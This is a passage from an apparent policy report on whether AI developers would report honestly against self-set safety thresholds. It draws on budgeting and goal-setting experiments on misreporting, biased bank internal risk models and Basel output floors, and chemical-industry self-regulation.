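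Peers outside the team can influence honesty too. Cardinaels and Jia told managers that either most or only a few people in an earlier experiment had reported honestly. Plähn notes that this information affected the managers' reports only if the firm also audited them. In his own first experiment, he found that honesty can rise when managers can punish one another for misreporting.

He also describes research in which people became much less willing to follow a norm after seeing others break it, but only slightly more willing after seeing others keep it. If developers respond the same way, publishing everyone's safety framework could spread bad habits faster than good ones, so regulators, customers or other developers would need to penalize the worst frameworks. Gallagher assumes something similar in predicting that other companies would copy Anthropic's thinner legal document.

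### What surveys of real organizations add

Accounting researchers have also surveyed managers in real organizations about how much say they have over their budgets and how much slack they build in. Schatzberg and Stevens report that in a 1973 study by Onsi, 80% of middle managers said they bargained for slack.

A meta-analysis by Rifa et al. pooled surveys from the public and private sectors and found that managers with more say in their budgets tended to create more slack. The relationship was small but statistically significant, fairly consistent across studies, and not significantly different between sectors. Individual studies of participation in budgeting have often disagreed, but many are small, and Derfuss (2009) points out in *The Relationship of Budgetary Participation and Reliance on Accounting Performance Measures* that the conflicts may just reflect sampling error.

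The small average could also hide two larger, opposing effects. *The Intervening Effect of Information Asymmetry on Budget Participation and Segment Slack* (2007) reports that managers who take part in budgeting reveal private information, which narrows their advantage over their superiors and so reduces slack. This offsets the opportunity that participation gives them to pad their budgets. The first effect is essentially premise 2, that proposing a target puts private knowledge on paper, and the second is premise 5.

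These results are compatible with the finding that trusted managers were the most honest, because surveys and experiments measure different things. An experimenter knows the true cost and can calculate exactly how far a request exceeds it. A survey researcher usually has to ask managers how much slack they create, and the most dishonest managers have reason to understate it. Experimenters also assign people to a budgeting rule at random. Real firms might give the managers they trust most a say in their budgets, or skilled bargainers might win both more influence and more slack. Most of the surveys that Rifa et al. pooled were taken at a single point in time, so they can't separate these explanations.

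The word "slack" can also refer to either the request or the budget. Suppose a manager whose cost is $3 truthfully requests $3, but her superior always grants $5. Her request contains no slack, but her budget contains $2. A survey that asks about easy budgets would count the $2, even though the honesty share would be 100%. In AI oversight, slack in the request would mean the regulator wasn't told the truth, while slack in the budget would mean the resulting threshold is lax. A correlation between participation and easy budgets is therefore weak evidence about honesty.

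### From small lies to AI thresholds

The experiments probably understate some of the pressures on an AI developer to be honest. Under the usual trust contract, the superior never discovers the true cost, and a liar faces no fine. The chance of discovery in the earlier inequality is therefore zero, so a participant who cares only about money should lie. Any honesty in these experiments comes from the participants' own preferences, whereas a regulator could add audits or penalties.

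People's preference for honesty may not hold when the stakes are larger. The finding that people don't lie more when lying pays more comes from experiments with payoffs of a few dollars. A student who gives up $2 to tell the truth might still lie if $100 million or her colleagues' jobs were at stake.

A developer's staff and shareholders also gain from a lax threshold, so a manager can tell herself that she is protecting them, as those who shared their slack seem to have done. The gain is also indirect, because the company earns money from a lax threshold only after it has released a model and sold access to it. Church, Kuang and Liu (2019), in *The effects of measurement basis and slack benefits on honesty*, found that people were less honest when slack paid them through an intermediate step than when it paid them directly. People were more honest when they wrote budgets in physical units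 instead of money, but the improvement was smaller when the benefit was indirect. So stating thresholds in test scores instead of dollars may make developers only a little more honest.

An AI developer has some protection that the experimental teams lacked, because its safety staff can object, resign or go to the authorities. The assistants in the shared-slack experiment were passive, and the experimenters deliberately gave them no way to blow the whistle. The follow-up experiment suggests that managers will find a shared gain harder to use as an excuse if they know that these employees want accurate reports.

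The largest difference between these experiments and AI oversight is uncertainty. Plähn notes that experimenters tell managers the exact cost so that any slack must be a misreport. A developer setting its own threshold has no such figure, so it can settle on a convenient reading of the evidence, as it can with ambiguous test results. If its staff consider any threshold from 20% to 50% defensible, it can propose 50% without lying. People who would feel guilty about claiming a $5 cost was $8 may feel no guilt about proposing 50%. The restraint that experimenters observe may therefore be weakest for the kind of threshold developers have to write.

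Uncertainty can also give an honest party reason to ask for slack. A manager who doesn't know her costs may request a cushion in case they turn out high. A legally cautious developer may likewise build a margin into its threshold, although people exposed to the risk would want the margin in the other direction. A regulator could separate uncertainty from slack by asking first for the range that the developer's staff consider plausible, and only then for the threshold it proposes. The developer could still choose 50%, but it would already have disclosed that its staff thought 20% might be right.

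## Whether people report more truthfully on goals they chose

Most of the budgeting experiments test whether people are honest when they propose a target. Premise 3, that people are more truthful about goals they own, also covers their honesty later, when they report whether they met the target. Businesses have used a version of this idea since the 1950s, but very few researchers have tested whether it makes people honest.

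### Drucker and self-control

In *The Practice of Management* (1954), the management writer Peter Drucker proposed "management by objectives and self-control". Each manager would draft the objectives for his own unit, and his superior would approve or reject them. Drucker described one company where each manager did this by writing a letter to his superior twice a year. The letter set out the goals of the superior's job and of the manager's own as he understood them, the standards he thought he had to meet, what he planned to do, and what the company did that helped or hindered him. Once the superior accepted the letter, it became the manager's charter.

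Drucker thought people would aim higher if they directed their own work than if a boss directed it. He thought they needed prompt figures on their own performance to do this, and he wanted the figures to go to the manager being measured, not to that manager's superior, who could use them for control. He praised General Electric, whose traveling auditors gave their report to the manager of the unit they had studied.

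This design removes much of the temptation to misreport because it requires less reporting. An AI regulator can't copy that part because it needs the test results. Drucker's design was stricter than the American state laws in one respect, since a manager's superiors could reject an objective, whereas no official in California, New York or Illinois has to approve a developer's thresholds. Many companies later had superiors review the results and tied pay to them, the practice Jensen attacked.

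Robert Rodgers and John Hunter pooled 70 studies of management by objectives programs in *Impact of Management by Objectives on Organizational Productivity* (1991) and found that productivity rose in 68 of them. The average gain was 56% where top executives strongly supported the program and took part in it, and 6% where they showed little commitment. Part of that gap may exist because executives stay committed to programs that are already working. The review measured how much organizations produced, so it can't show whether managers reported missed objectives truthfully.

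### Choosing a goal or hearing the reasons for it

By the 1980s, psychologists disagreed about whether people become more committed to a goal when they help set it. Gary Latham's studies suggested it made little difference, while Miriam Erez's suggested it mattered a great deal. *It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, recounts how Latham and Erez reviewed each other's work and then designed experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator.

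They published the results in 1988. The two sides had disagreed mainly because they assigned goals differently. Erez's experimenters had stated the goal curtly, without explanation, while Latham's had given reasons for it and encouraged people to think they could reach it. People who heard the reasons were about as committed, and performed about as well, as people who had helped set the goal. A regulator that explains how it arrived at a threshold might therefore get most of the commitment that a self-set threshold would bring.

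These experiments measured commitment and performance, not honesty. The same is true of a field experiment in Goerg and Kube's *Goals (th)at Work?* (2013). Output rose both when workers chose their own goals and when the employer set them, but the employer could observe output perfectly, so no worker could have misreported it.

Bhargava and Hyde (2023) studied employees who chose their own goals for rewards of $69 to $4,500. They estimated that nearly half chose a goal below the one that would have paid best on average. These employees lost an average of 46% of their potential rewards, even though employees tended to overestimate their own productivity. People sometimes choose easy goals, then, even when doing so costs them money. A developer that sets a lax threshold may likewise just want to be sure of keeping its commitment.

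### Lying about a near miss

In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 undergraduates an opportunity to lie. The students made words out of seven letters in seven one-minute rounds. The researchers told one group to do its best, gave a second group a goal of nine words per round, and gave a third group the same goal plus $2 for every round in which they reached it. Nine words was a hard goal, set at the 90th percentile in a pilot study.

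Afterward, the students checked their own work with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made nine valid words. The experimenters left the room, and the students put their workbooks and answer sheets in separate sealed boxes. The students didn't know that the researchers could match each workbook to its answer sheet by the letters in the final round, which were different for every student.

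| | Do your best | Goal of nine words | Goal plus $2 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Made a false claim at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Average share of missed rounds falsely claimed | 3% | 8% | 13% |
| False claims in rounds with exactly eight valid words | 4 of 27 | 10 of 29 | 16 of 33 |

The goal without money led to significantly more false claims. Adding money increased them further, but the increase was not statistically significant. Students lied mostly about near misses. In the goal groups, students who lied about some missed rounds and were honest about others averaged 7.5 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5.0 in the rounds they reported honestly. Carelessness would also have led students to deny rounds in which they had succeeded, but in the goal groups false claims were significantly more common than false denials.

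The students in the third group paid themselves from an envelope of dollar bills. Many took money for rounds they had falsely claimed, but only one took money for a round they hadn't claimed, and that student took just one dollar. Apparently, it was easier to take the money after lying on the form, which gave them an excuse, than to take it without one. A company's official test report could provide the same kind of excuse.

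Schweitzer and colleagues also asked students in the two goal groups how committed they were to the goal. More committed students made more words, but students who lied did not differ significantly in commitment from those who didn't. This is a small piece of evidence against premise 3, which holds only if commitment makes people more honest. However, the researchers set every goal in the experiment, and they noted that people might behave differently with goals they had set themselves. They also expected goals to cause less dishonesty where others can see how someone performed, whereas the students in this experiment believed they were anonymous.

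Later experiments differ on how much a goal alone increases cheating. *Goal-Based Systems and Cheating* (Chao and Larkin, 2017) found that targets alone caused very little cheating, but that it rose substantially when the targets came with comparisons between people or more pay for each extra unit. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* (Cadsby, Song and Tapon, 2010), which used a similar word task, participants who earned a bonus for reaching a target over-claimed significantly more than those whose pay rose with every word or depended on a tournament, although all three groups produced about the same number of words. In another word task, in *Susceptibility to the ‘dark side’ of goal-setting* (2015), a specific goal led to more overstatement only among people inclined to find moral justifications for bad conduct.

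According to *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals*, people behave less ethically after several hard goals in a row because their self-control runs down. Psychologists have since had trouble reproducing this loss of self-control in large studies, so the explanation may be wrong even if the pattern is real. The pattern may matter for AI developers, who face their thresholds again with each new model.

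Chao and Larkin's finding about comparisons complicates premise 6, that a common yardstick exposes outliers. If a government published every developer's result on the same test, each developer would have a stronger reason to produce a misleading one. The shared test would then make reporting more honest only if the regulator could check the results.

### The dispute over "Goals Gone Wild"

In *Goals Gone Wild*, two of the researchers behind the word experiment and two colleagues argued that managers use goals too freely (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009). They drew on experiments and corporate scandals, including one at Sears. In the early 1990s, Sears set difficult goals for the staff who sold car repairs. California regulators found that its shops had performed unnecessary repairs 90% of the time, and the chairman admitted that the goals had created an environment in which "mistakes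 did occur".

Locke and Latham replied in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?*, accusing the critics of relying on anecdotes and selected findings and neglecting a very large body of research in which goals had worked. The critics' rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), compares goals to a potent medication that can both help and harm and needs careful prescription and close monitoring.

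Locke and Latham had the stronger case on performance, where hundreds of studies support them. Those studies provide little evidence about honesty, because most of them gave participants no chance to lie. The critics had more evidence on honesty, but it was limited to an experiment and some suggestive scandals. Neither side had tested whether it matters who sets the goal, though *Goals Gone Wild* advises managers that people commit more to goals they help to set and may be tempted to choose easy ones.

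### A direct comparison

Very few studies compare chosen with assigned goals and also measure lying, although premise 3 depends on such evidence. The most direct test is a working paper by Sawada and Taguchi (2022), *Unintended Consequences of Budget Participation and Performance Misreporting*. They recruited 378 full-time American workers online and gave them 90 seconds to drag as many of 40 sliders as they could to the middle of a scale. There were four paid rounds. A worker who reported reaching the target earned 50 cents, and the instructions said plainly that a lie would go undetected.

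Half of the workers chose their own target, 31.6 on average, from a range of 30 to 35 that a fictional boss had proposed. The others had a fixed target of 32. The researchers expected the workers who chose to feel more responsible and therefore report more honestly, but they reported less honestly. Workers who had chosen their target overstated their score in 77.7% of the rounds in which they missed it, compared with 56.2% for workers with an imposed target. Those who chose also used 42% of the available room for exaggeration, compared with 31% for the others. On the measure used for the budgeting results, the honesty share was therefore 58% for chosen targets and 69% for imposed ones.

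The experiment has several weaknesses. Sawada and Taguchi ran the sessions with chosen targets first so that they could set a matching target for the other group, and this order may have made the two groups differ. They also excluded 27 people who had misunderstood the instructions, 25 of them from the imposed group. These exclusions probably don't explain the result, because even if all 25 had missed the target in every round and lied each time, the imposed group's rate would have risen only to about 63%. Their significance test is weaker evidence than it appears, because it treats four rounds by the same person as if they came from four people.

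The near-miss pattern didn't reappear either. Workers lied in 91% of the rounds where they fell furthest short and in 45% of the rounds where they came closest. Many of the lowest scorers may not have bothered with the sliders, since the bonus depended only on what they reported. The difference between chosen and imposed targets was clearest in the middle of the range, among workers who had made some effort but were not close to the target.

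Sawada and Taguchi think that choosing a target made workers feel responsible for reaching it, even by lying. However, in their supplementary estimates for that middle range, workers who felt more responsible lied less often in both groups, though the relationship was only about a third as strong among those who had chosen their target. Choosing may therefore have weakened a restraint on lying instead of creating a new motive for it. The workers answered the questions about responsibility after making their reports, so lying could have changed their answers.

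Some evidence does support premise 3. Barsky (2011), in *Investigating the Effects of Moral Disengagement and Participation on Unethical Work Behavior*, argued that people who help set their goals are less likely to act on rationalizations for misconduct. A laboratory simulation and a field survey largely supported this. The honesty of trusted managers in Krishnan and colleagues' budgeting experiment also counts in favor of the premise, but those managers faced different financial incentives from the rest, so ownership may not have been the cause.

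The budgeting and slider results could both be right, because they concern different reports. People may set a fairly honest target when someone trusts them to, and then lie about missing it. If so, an AI regulator that relied on self-set thresholds would get better information about where safeguards should begin and worse information about whether a model had reached that point.

The slider experiment also held strictness nearly constant, since most people would miss even the easiest target available. Workers free to choose a target of 15 would have met it more often and had less reason to lie, so their reports would have been more honest only because the target was easier.

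Researchers could cheaply run a better experiment by letting half of the participants choose any target and giving each of the others a target that one of the choosers had picked. If they ran both groups at the same time, any difference in lying between the groups would come from having chosen the target. To resemble AI oversight more closely, they could also make participants pay whenever they reported crossing a threshold.

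### Effort and the cost of admitting failure

Premise 3 can support the claim that people often work harder toward goals they care about, and that choosing a goal can lead them to care about it. Caring about a goal can also make failure harder to admit. Welsh, Baer and colleagues (2020) argue in *Motivated to disengage* that high goals change how people judge a questionable act, as well as how much they want to succeed. This could lead a developer's staff to make the same sincere but convenient judgments as a high trigger cost could.

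AI developers usually find it embarrassing to admit that the safeguards they promised aren't ready, but not that a model has become very capable, since they set out to build one. Anthropic's old commitment to pause meant that it might have to admit its safeguards weren't ready. Karnofsky's account of feeling pressure not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold fits this explanation, but the cost of a pause could have produced the same pressure even if pride played no part.

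Many employees of a large company may also feel little ownership of its thresholds. The manager Drucker described wrote his own objectives and answered for them. An engineer who tests a model in 2026 may have had no part in writing the company's framework, in which case its thresholds are imposed on her just as a government's would be. The executives who approved the framework are more likely to feel that it is theirs. At OpenAI, its leaders also decide whether to accept the recommended safeguards, so any reluctance to admit failure would affect the people with the most power over what the company does next.

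A regulator could make failure easier to admit by changing what it asks developers to promise. *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* (Welsh, Bush and colleagues, 2019) found that learning goals, which ask people to work out how to do something instead of reaching a specific result, reduced unethical behavior without reducing performance. A developer could promise to find out with outside testers, by a certain date, what share of a set of dangerous tasks its model can complete. It would keep that promise whether it reported 60% or 10%.

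## Banks that measure their own risk against banks that use the regulator's formula

Most participants in these experiments could gain only a few dollars by misreporting, but banks can save billions of euros by understating their risk, because regulators use banks' estimates to decide how much capital each bank must hold. Some banks produce these estimates with their own models, while others apply a standard formula. Researchers can check the estimates against later losses, which makes banking the closest natural comparison to AI developers that test their own models.

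### How estimated risk determines capital

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in, as opposed to what it has borrowed from depositors and others. Capital absorbs losses, so regulators require a minimum. Banks tend to prefer less, partly because deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout shift some of their losses to the public.

The Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators from many countries, writes the international standards. The minimum for each loan is

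required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount of the loan

Under the committee's 1988 agreement, Basel I, ordinary company loans all had a risk weight of 100%, so a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a solid manufacturer as for a loan to a struggling one. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, kept a version of this standard formula but let banks use their own models instead if a supervisor approved them. A bank with an approved model estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and the committee's curve converts that probability into a risk weight.

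In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), Behn, Haselmann and Vig calculated what the curve implies for a typical German company. The table applies their figures to a €10 million loan without collateral.

| Method | Reported probability of default | Risk weight | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | Not used | 100% | €800,000 |
| Bank's own model | 0.54% | 76% | €609,000 |
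| Bank's own model | 0.38% | 65% | €519,000 |

Reporting 0.38% instead of 0.54% frees €90,000 of capital, which the bank can use to support other lending. The curve is steepest for safe borrowers, so a given percentage-point cut saves the most capital on the safest loans.

Banks don't choose the limit under either method. The Basel Committee set the 8% capital requirement and the risk-weight curve, and a bank that uses its own model supplies only the risk measurements. The AI equivalent is a developer that tests its model against a threshold set by the government. Bank models are therefore good evidence about whether companies measure honestly against an imposed threshold, but weak evidence about whether they would choose an honest threshold themselves.

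### The same German firms under two methods

Of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied, 45 applied to use their own models. They were the largest banks and made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved each model separately, and only after the bank had used it internally for at least three years, so banks moved their loans to the new method in stages. During the transition, a bank could have some loans under its own models and others under the standard formula. It reported default probabilities for all of them, but these affected its capital requirement only for the loans it had moved.

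Suppose a toolmaker borrows from two of these banks in 2009. One bank has already moved its loan to the toolmaker onto its own models, while the other is waiting for approval. Both estimate the chance that the same firm will default within a year, so their figures should be similar. But the reported probability was on average 22% to 29% lower where it affected the bank's capital requirement. The difference remained after accounting for some banks being more optimistic than others in a given year.

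These are the averages for the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012:

| | Loans under the bank's own models | Loans still under the standard formula |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted defaults | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual defaults | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks' risk predictions were slightly too high when they had no effect on capital, but about a third too low when they did. Predictions for loans under the banks' own models were too low in all five years, which included both a recession and a recovery, so an unexpected crisis can't explain the whole gap.

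The researchers roughly estimate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, if they had used actual default rates for the unsecured part of these loans. Most of that came from the quarter of loans that the banks rated safest. The banks gave those loans an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of them defaulted. Sorting loans by the bank's own estimate exaggerates this pattern, because honest underestimates also end up in the lowest group. But sorting can't explain why banks with less capital also reported lower probabilities than better-capitalized banks did for the same firm in the same year.

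### What the banks charged

A lender usually charges more if it thinks a borrower is risky. The banks charged higher interest on loans assessed with their own models than on loans under the regulator's formula, even to the same firm in the same year. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew about risks they left out of their reports. If so, the banks' low risk estimates were dishonest as well as wrong.

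This evidence is valuable because researchers can rarely observe what a company privately believes, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers had to infer interest rates from firms' accounts, and could do so for only about 12,000 of nearly 300,000 yearly loan records. Banks may also charge more for reasons other than default risk, such as a borrower's weak bargaining position. A loan officer could raise a price immediately, but the bank needed the supervisor's permission to change an approved model, so it could have put new information into its prices sooner than into its reports without meaning to mislead anyone.

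Behn and colleagues tested that last explanation by comparing two versions of the model-based method. In one, banks estimated only the default probability, while in the other they also estimated how much they would lose after a default. The banks that estimated both had lower risk weights and higher losses. If rigid rules were the problem, the extra freedom should have helped.

The bias came mainly from new loans. Banks don't seem to have cut their estimates for existing borrowers when they moved those loans to their own models, a change supervisors would probably have noticed. In 2009, banks underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more on loans from the year after the reform than on loans from the year before it. Loans under the standard formula showed no such change. The bias may have arisen because banks stopped entering unfavorable judgments, such as doubts about a firm's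 management, into their models.

Another is a "winner's curse". If ten banks honestly estimate a firm's risk, the most optimistic may offer the best terms and win the loan, and only its estimate enters the records. AI developers could produce a similar bias if each released whichever model its tests happened to rate as safest. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and much of the bias may have come from the kind of sincere but convenient judgments discussed earlier.

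Supervisors had approved all of these models, but they assessed them one at a time and couldn't see the interest rates on individual loans. The researchers found the bias by pooling five years of data from all 45 banks.

### Low capital and low estimates

American data show a similar pattern. In a syndicated loan, several banks share one loan to one borrower. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares how fifteen large banks rated such loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities for the same loan. The difference was up to one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted value by 33%.

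The pattern also held within individual banks over time, so some banks' consistent optimism can't alone explain it. It was concentrated in loans to privately held companies, where banks have more room for judgment. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained loan prices less well, which suggests that they were less informative as well as too low. However, some of the banks were still in a trial period in which their estimates didn't yet determine their capital requirements, so they were either preparing for the new rules or had other reasons to report low figures.

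Banks can also disagree honestly. In a Federal Reserve paper on nine banks, Firestone and Rezende found large differences in default estimates, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues trace disagreement over the same borrower to differences in models and private information as well as to incentives. A regulator that treated every low estimate as a lie would punish some banks for having better information.

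Banks also estimate the risk of the securities and currencies they trade, and report a "value at risk", a loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with accurate estimates should exceed this loss an average of 0.63 times per quarter. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly reports from large American, Canadian and European banks. The average was 0.09 times per quarter from 2002 to 2006, which suggests that banks overstated their risk in calm years, and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009.

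Sudden market swings explain some of that increase, but breaches were also more common at banks that had just lost capital. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches the following quarter, even after adjusting for market-wide shocks and lasting differences between banks. In the earlier inequality, a shortage of capital raises C, the cost of an honest report. The penalty for a low estimate comes months later, when the bank may find it easier to raise money.

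That penalty is a higher capital requirement. Regulators multiply a bank's value at risk by three, and raise the multiplier to as much as four if the bank has more than four breaches in a year. A fifth breach also brings closer and more expensive scrutiny. Banks just past this threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank's model is unlikely to get much worse at exactly that point, but its incentives change sharply because it has already incurred much of the penalty for being caught. An AI regulator that relied on one large penalty for a first false report could create the same problem.

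Regulators still use these penalties. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* describes how the Federal Reserve made JP Morgan hold billions more in capital after the market turmoil that followed the April 2025 tariffs.

### What a standard formula leaves out

The standard formula largely avoids dishonest estimates because it doesn't use the bank's own estimates, but it also ignores what the bank knows. A bank needs €800,000 of capital for a €10 million loan to a company whether the company's probability of default is 0.1% or 2%. The bank can usually charge the riskier company more, so the formula encourages it to make the riskier loan, which it can do without misreporting anything. Regulators developed Basel II partly to remove this incentive.

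For trading, the standard approach adds up separate capital charges for each kind of risk. It ignores that gains on some holdings tend to offset losses on others, so it requires too much capital from a well-diversified bank. The main argument for internal models, made by the Chicago Fed, is that they use the bank's greater expertise to measure its risk. This argument applies premise 1, that the regulated company knows more, to measurement.

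The German data partly support this defense. The models supervisors had approved ranked borrowers by default risk more accurately than the models still awaiting approval, although their predictions were too low overall. A regulator could have learned a lot from the banks' rankings while distrusting the predicted levels of risk. Likewise, an AI developer's tests might correctly show which of its models is most dangerous but understate how dangerous they all are.

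Regulators could also build the models themselves. Behn and colleagues expect this would reduce bias, but they doubt it would solve the problem, because banks would change their lending to suit any fixed model. They lean toward simpler rules that leave banks less discretion, though they don't claim to have shown that such rules would make the public better off. They didn't weigh the extra lending that lower capital requirements made possible.

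### Output floors

In 2017, the Basel Committee kept internal models but limited how much banks could gain from them. It raised the minimum default probability that a bank may report, wrote more detailed rules for estimation, and introduced an "output floor". Once fully in force, the floor keeps a bank's total risk-weighted assets at or above 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give.

Under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, as amended in 2024, the floor began at 50% in 2025, stands at 55% in 2026 and rises to 72.5% in 2030. Britain has scheduled its version to begin in January 2027.

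Suppose all of a bank's loans were like the €10 million loan above. At 72.5%, the bank would need at least €580,000 for each one, so reporting 0.38% instead of 0.54% would save it €29,000 per loan, not €90,000. At the 2026 level of 55%, the minimum would be €440,000, so the bank would still save €90,000.

Once a bank reaches the floor, lowering its risk estimates further doesn't reduce the capital it must hold. Its estimates may then become more accurate, as they were for German loans where the estimates didn't affect capital requirements. But the estimates would no longer determine the bank's capital, and a bank with unusually safe loans would have less reason to keep them safe. An AI regulator could similarly require basic safeguards for every large model and limit how much developers' own tests can reduce the other requirements.

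### Letting a bank name its own limit

A proposal from the 1990s came much closer to a self-set threshold. In *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995), the Federal Reserve asked for comments on "pre-commitment", an idea from two of its economists, Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien. A bank would name the most it expected to lose on trading over the next few months and hold that much capital. If it lost more, it would face a penalty, such as a fine that rose with the excess.

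The bank has to balance the cost of holding capital against the risk of a fine. If a dollar of capital costs k for the period, and the fine is f for each dollar of excess loss, the bank does best to raise its limit until

k = f × (probability that losses exceed the limit)

If capital costs 2 cents per dollar each quarter and the fine is $2 per dollar, the bank should choose a limit it expects to exceed 1% of the time. If the fine is 20 cents, it should choose a limit it expects to exceed 10% of the time. As with the Soviet bonus, the regulator decides how cautious the figure should be, and choosing a lax limit costs the bank money.

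The scheme depends on the bank being able to pay the fine. Kupiec and O'Brien (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach*, modeled twelve hypothetical banks that could gamble at the expense of the deposit insurer. A fine of $1 per dollar of excess loss removed 69% of the subsidy the banks received from underpriced insurance. Raising the fine to $2 removed another 15%, and raising it to $3 only 1% more. A few banks kept gambling because a loss would leave them insolvent and the regulator unable to collect. Kupiec and O'Brien concluded that such banks would need direct supervision. Regulators would face the same problem with an AI developer close to bankruptcy.

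Ten large banks tried pre-commitment for a year from October 1996. *Pilot Exercise* (Considine, 1998) reported that no bank exceeded its limit and that the participants considered the approach viable. The report gave the participants' own views, and Considine led the bankers' association that organized the trial. The banks generally committed much less capital than they estimated the internal-models rule would require, and they took this as a sign that the rule was excessive.

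The trial barely tested the idea. According to the report's figures, every bank made a trading profit in every quarter, so none would have breached even a loss limit of zero. The banks also assumed that disclosure would be the only penalty for a breach. They wanted regulators to adopt this penalty permanently, and they wanted the new approach to replace the existing rule rather than add to it. American Banker's *Precommitment System For Market-Risk Capital Said to Succeed* noted that any change would need the Basel Committee's approval, and the committee never adopted the approach.

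Critics doubted that fining a bank would influence the people taking the risks. Daripa and Varotto (1998), in *Value at Risk and Precommitment*, argue that shareholders pay the fine, while a trader who wants to become a star gains from large wins and loses little from large losses. They suggested putting a bank under a fixed formula for a while after each breach, so that a trader who caused one would have less freedom afterwards. Duchateau (1998), in *Some Difficulties with the Pre-commitment Approach*, objected that the penalties would be inefficient and could add to financial instability, and that the scheme would sideline supervisors.

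### What banking has that AI lacks

The researchers could detect the bias in German banks because defaults are common. There were roughly 6,000 defaults in five years among the loans assessed with the banks' own models. AI developers, by contrast, are mainly trying to estimate the risk of catastrophes that have never happened.

Different banks also lend to the same firms, so researchers can compare their estimates of the same risk. AI developers mostly test only their own models, so if one reports less danger than the others, it may simply have built a safer model.

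AI also has no equivalent of the interest rate. The price of using a model reflects computing costs and demand much more than the chance that someone will use it to build a weapon, so it reveals little about how large the developer believes that risk is. Internal emails or the company's spending on safeguards might give some indication, but outsiders rarely see either.

A regulator could supply the missing comparison by having several developers run their tests on the same openly available model. The developers would have little reason to report a low figure for that model, just as banks had little reason to do so for the German loans still under the standard formula. The regulator could then have an outside evaluator compare the shared model's capabilities with those of each developer's own models. If a developer readily found dangerous abilities in the shared model but not in an equally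 capable model of its own, the regulator would have good reason to examine that developer's tests.

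## What self-regulation and self-reporting have achieved in other industries

Researchers found the bias in German banks' models by waiting for borrowers to default. Inspectors can check pollution claims much sooner, by returning to the same chimney or drain and taking another reading. Environmental regulators have also tried many of the arrangements that people now propose for AI, including self-set targets, lower fines for companies that report their own violations, compulsory plans and outside audits.

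### Responsible Care

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989, the industry's main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a program called Responsible Care and required all its members to join.

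Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own performance targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could arguably comply with a trivial cut, such as using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the results to the association, signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check the results. By the late 1990s, the association had not expelled any member for failing to follow the codes.

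King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the Responsible Care program with the rest of the American chemical industry from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They totaled each plant's releases of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the result with the amount expected from a plant of its size and line of business.

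By this measure, companies that joined were dirtier than those that didn't, and they improved no faster. In the main comparison, they improved significantly more slowly. After 1990, yearly emission cuts grew by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members.

The finding that members did no better than other companies is more certain than the finding that they did worse. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant, although that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The emission figures also came from the companies' own reports to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported more carefully.

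Membership also made good and bad companies harder to tell apart. Without the program, companies would have answered their critics differently, and outsiders could have learned from the differences. King and Lenox warn that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen". This matters for premise 6, that a common yardstick exposes outliers, because Responsible Care companies shared a label but were not measured in the same way. A joint AI safety standard would have the same weakness if each developer decided what the standard required and whether it had complied.

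The nuclear industry's equivalent, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, seems to have worked much better. It dealt with fewer companies, which competed less with one another, and it had a government regulator behind it. The institute twice sent its own assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programs draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

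Companies need pressure to regulate themselves partly because the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, as Lenox (2004) explains in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*. Each company can therefore hope that the others will make the effort.

### Climate targets that disappeared

Corporate targets for cutting greenhouse gases resemble self-set AI thresholds more closely, because each company publishes a figure and a date. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies with targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 88 missed their targets, and another 320 had targets that disappeared from their disclosures.

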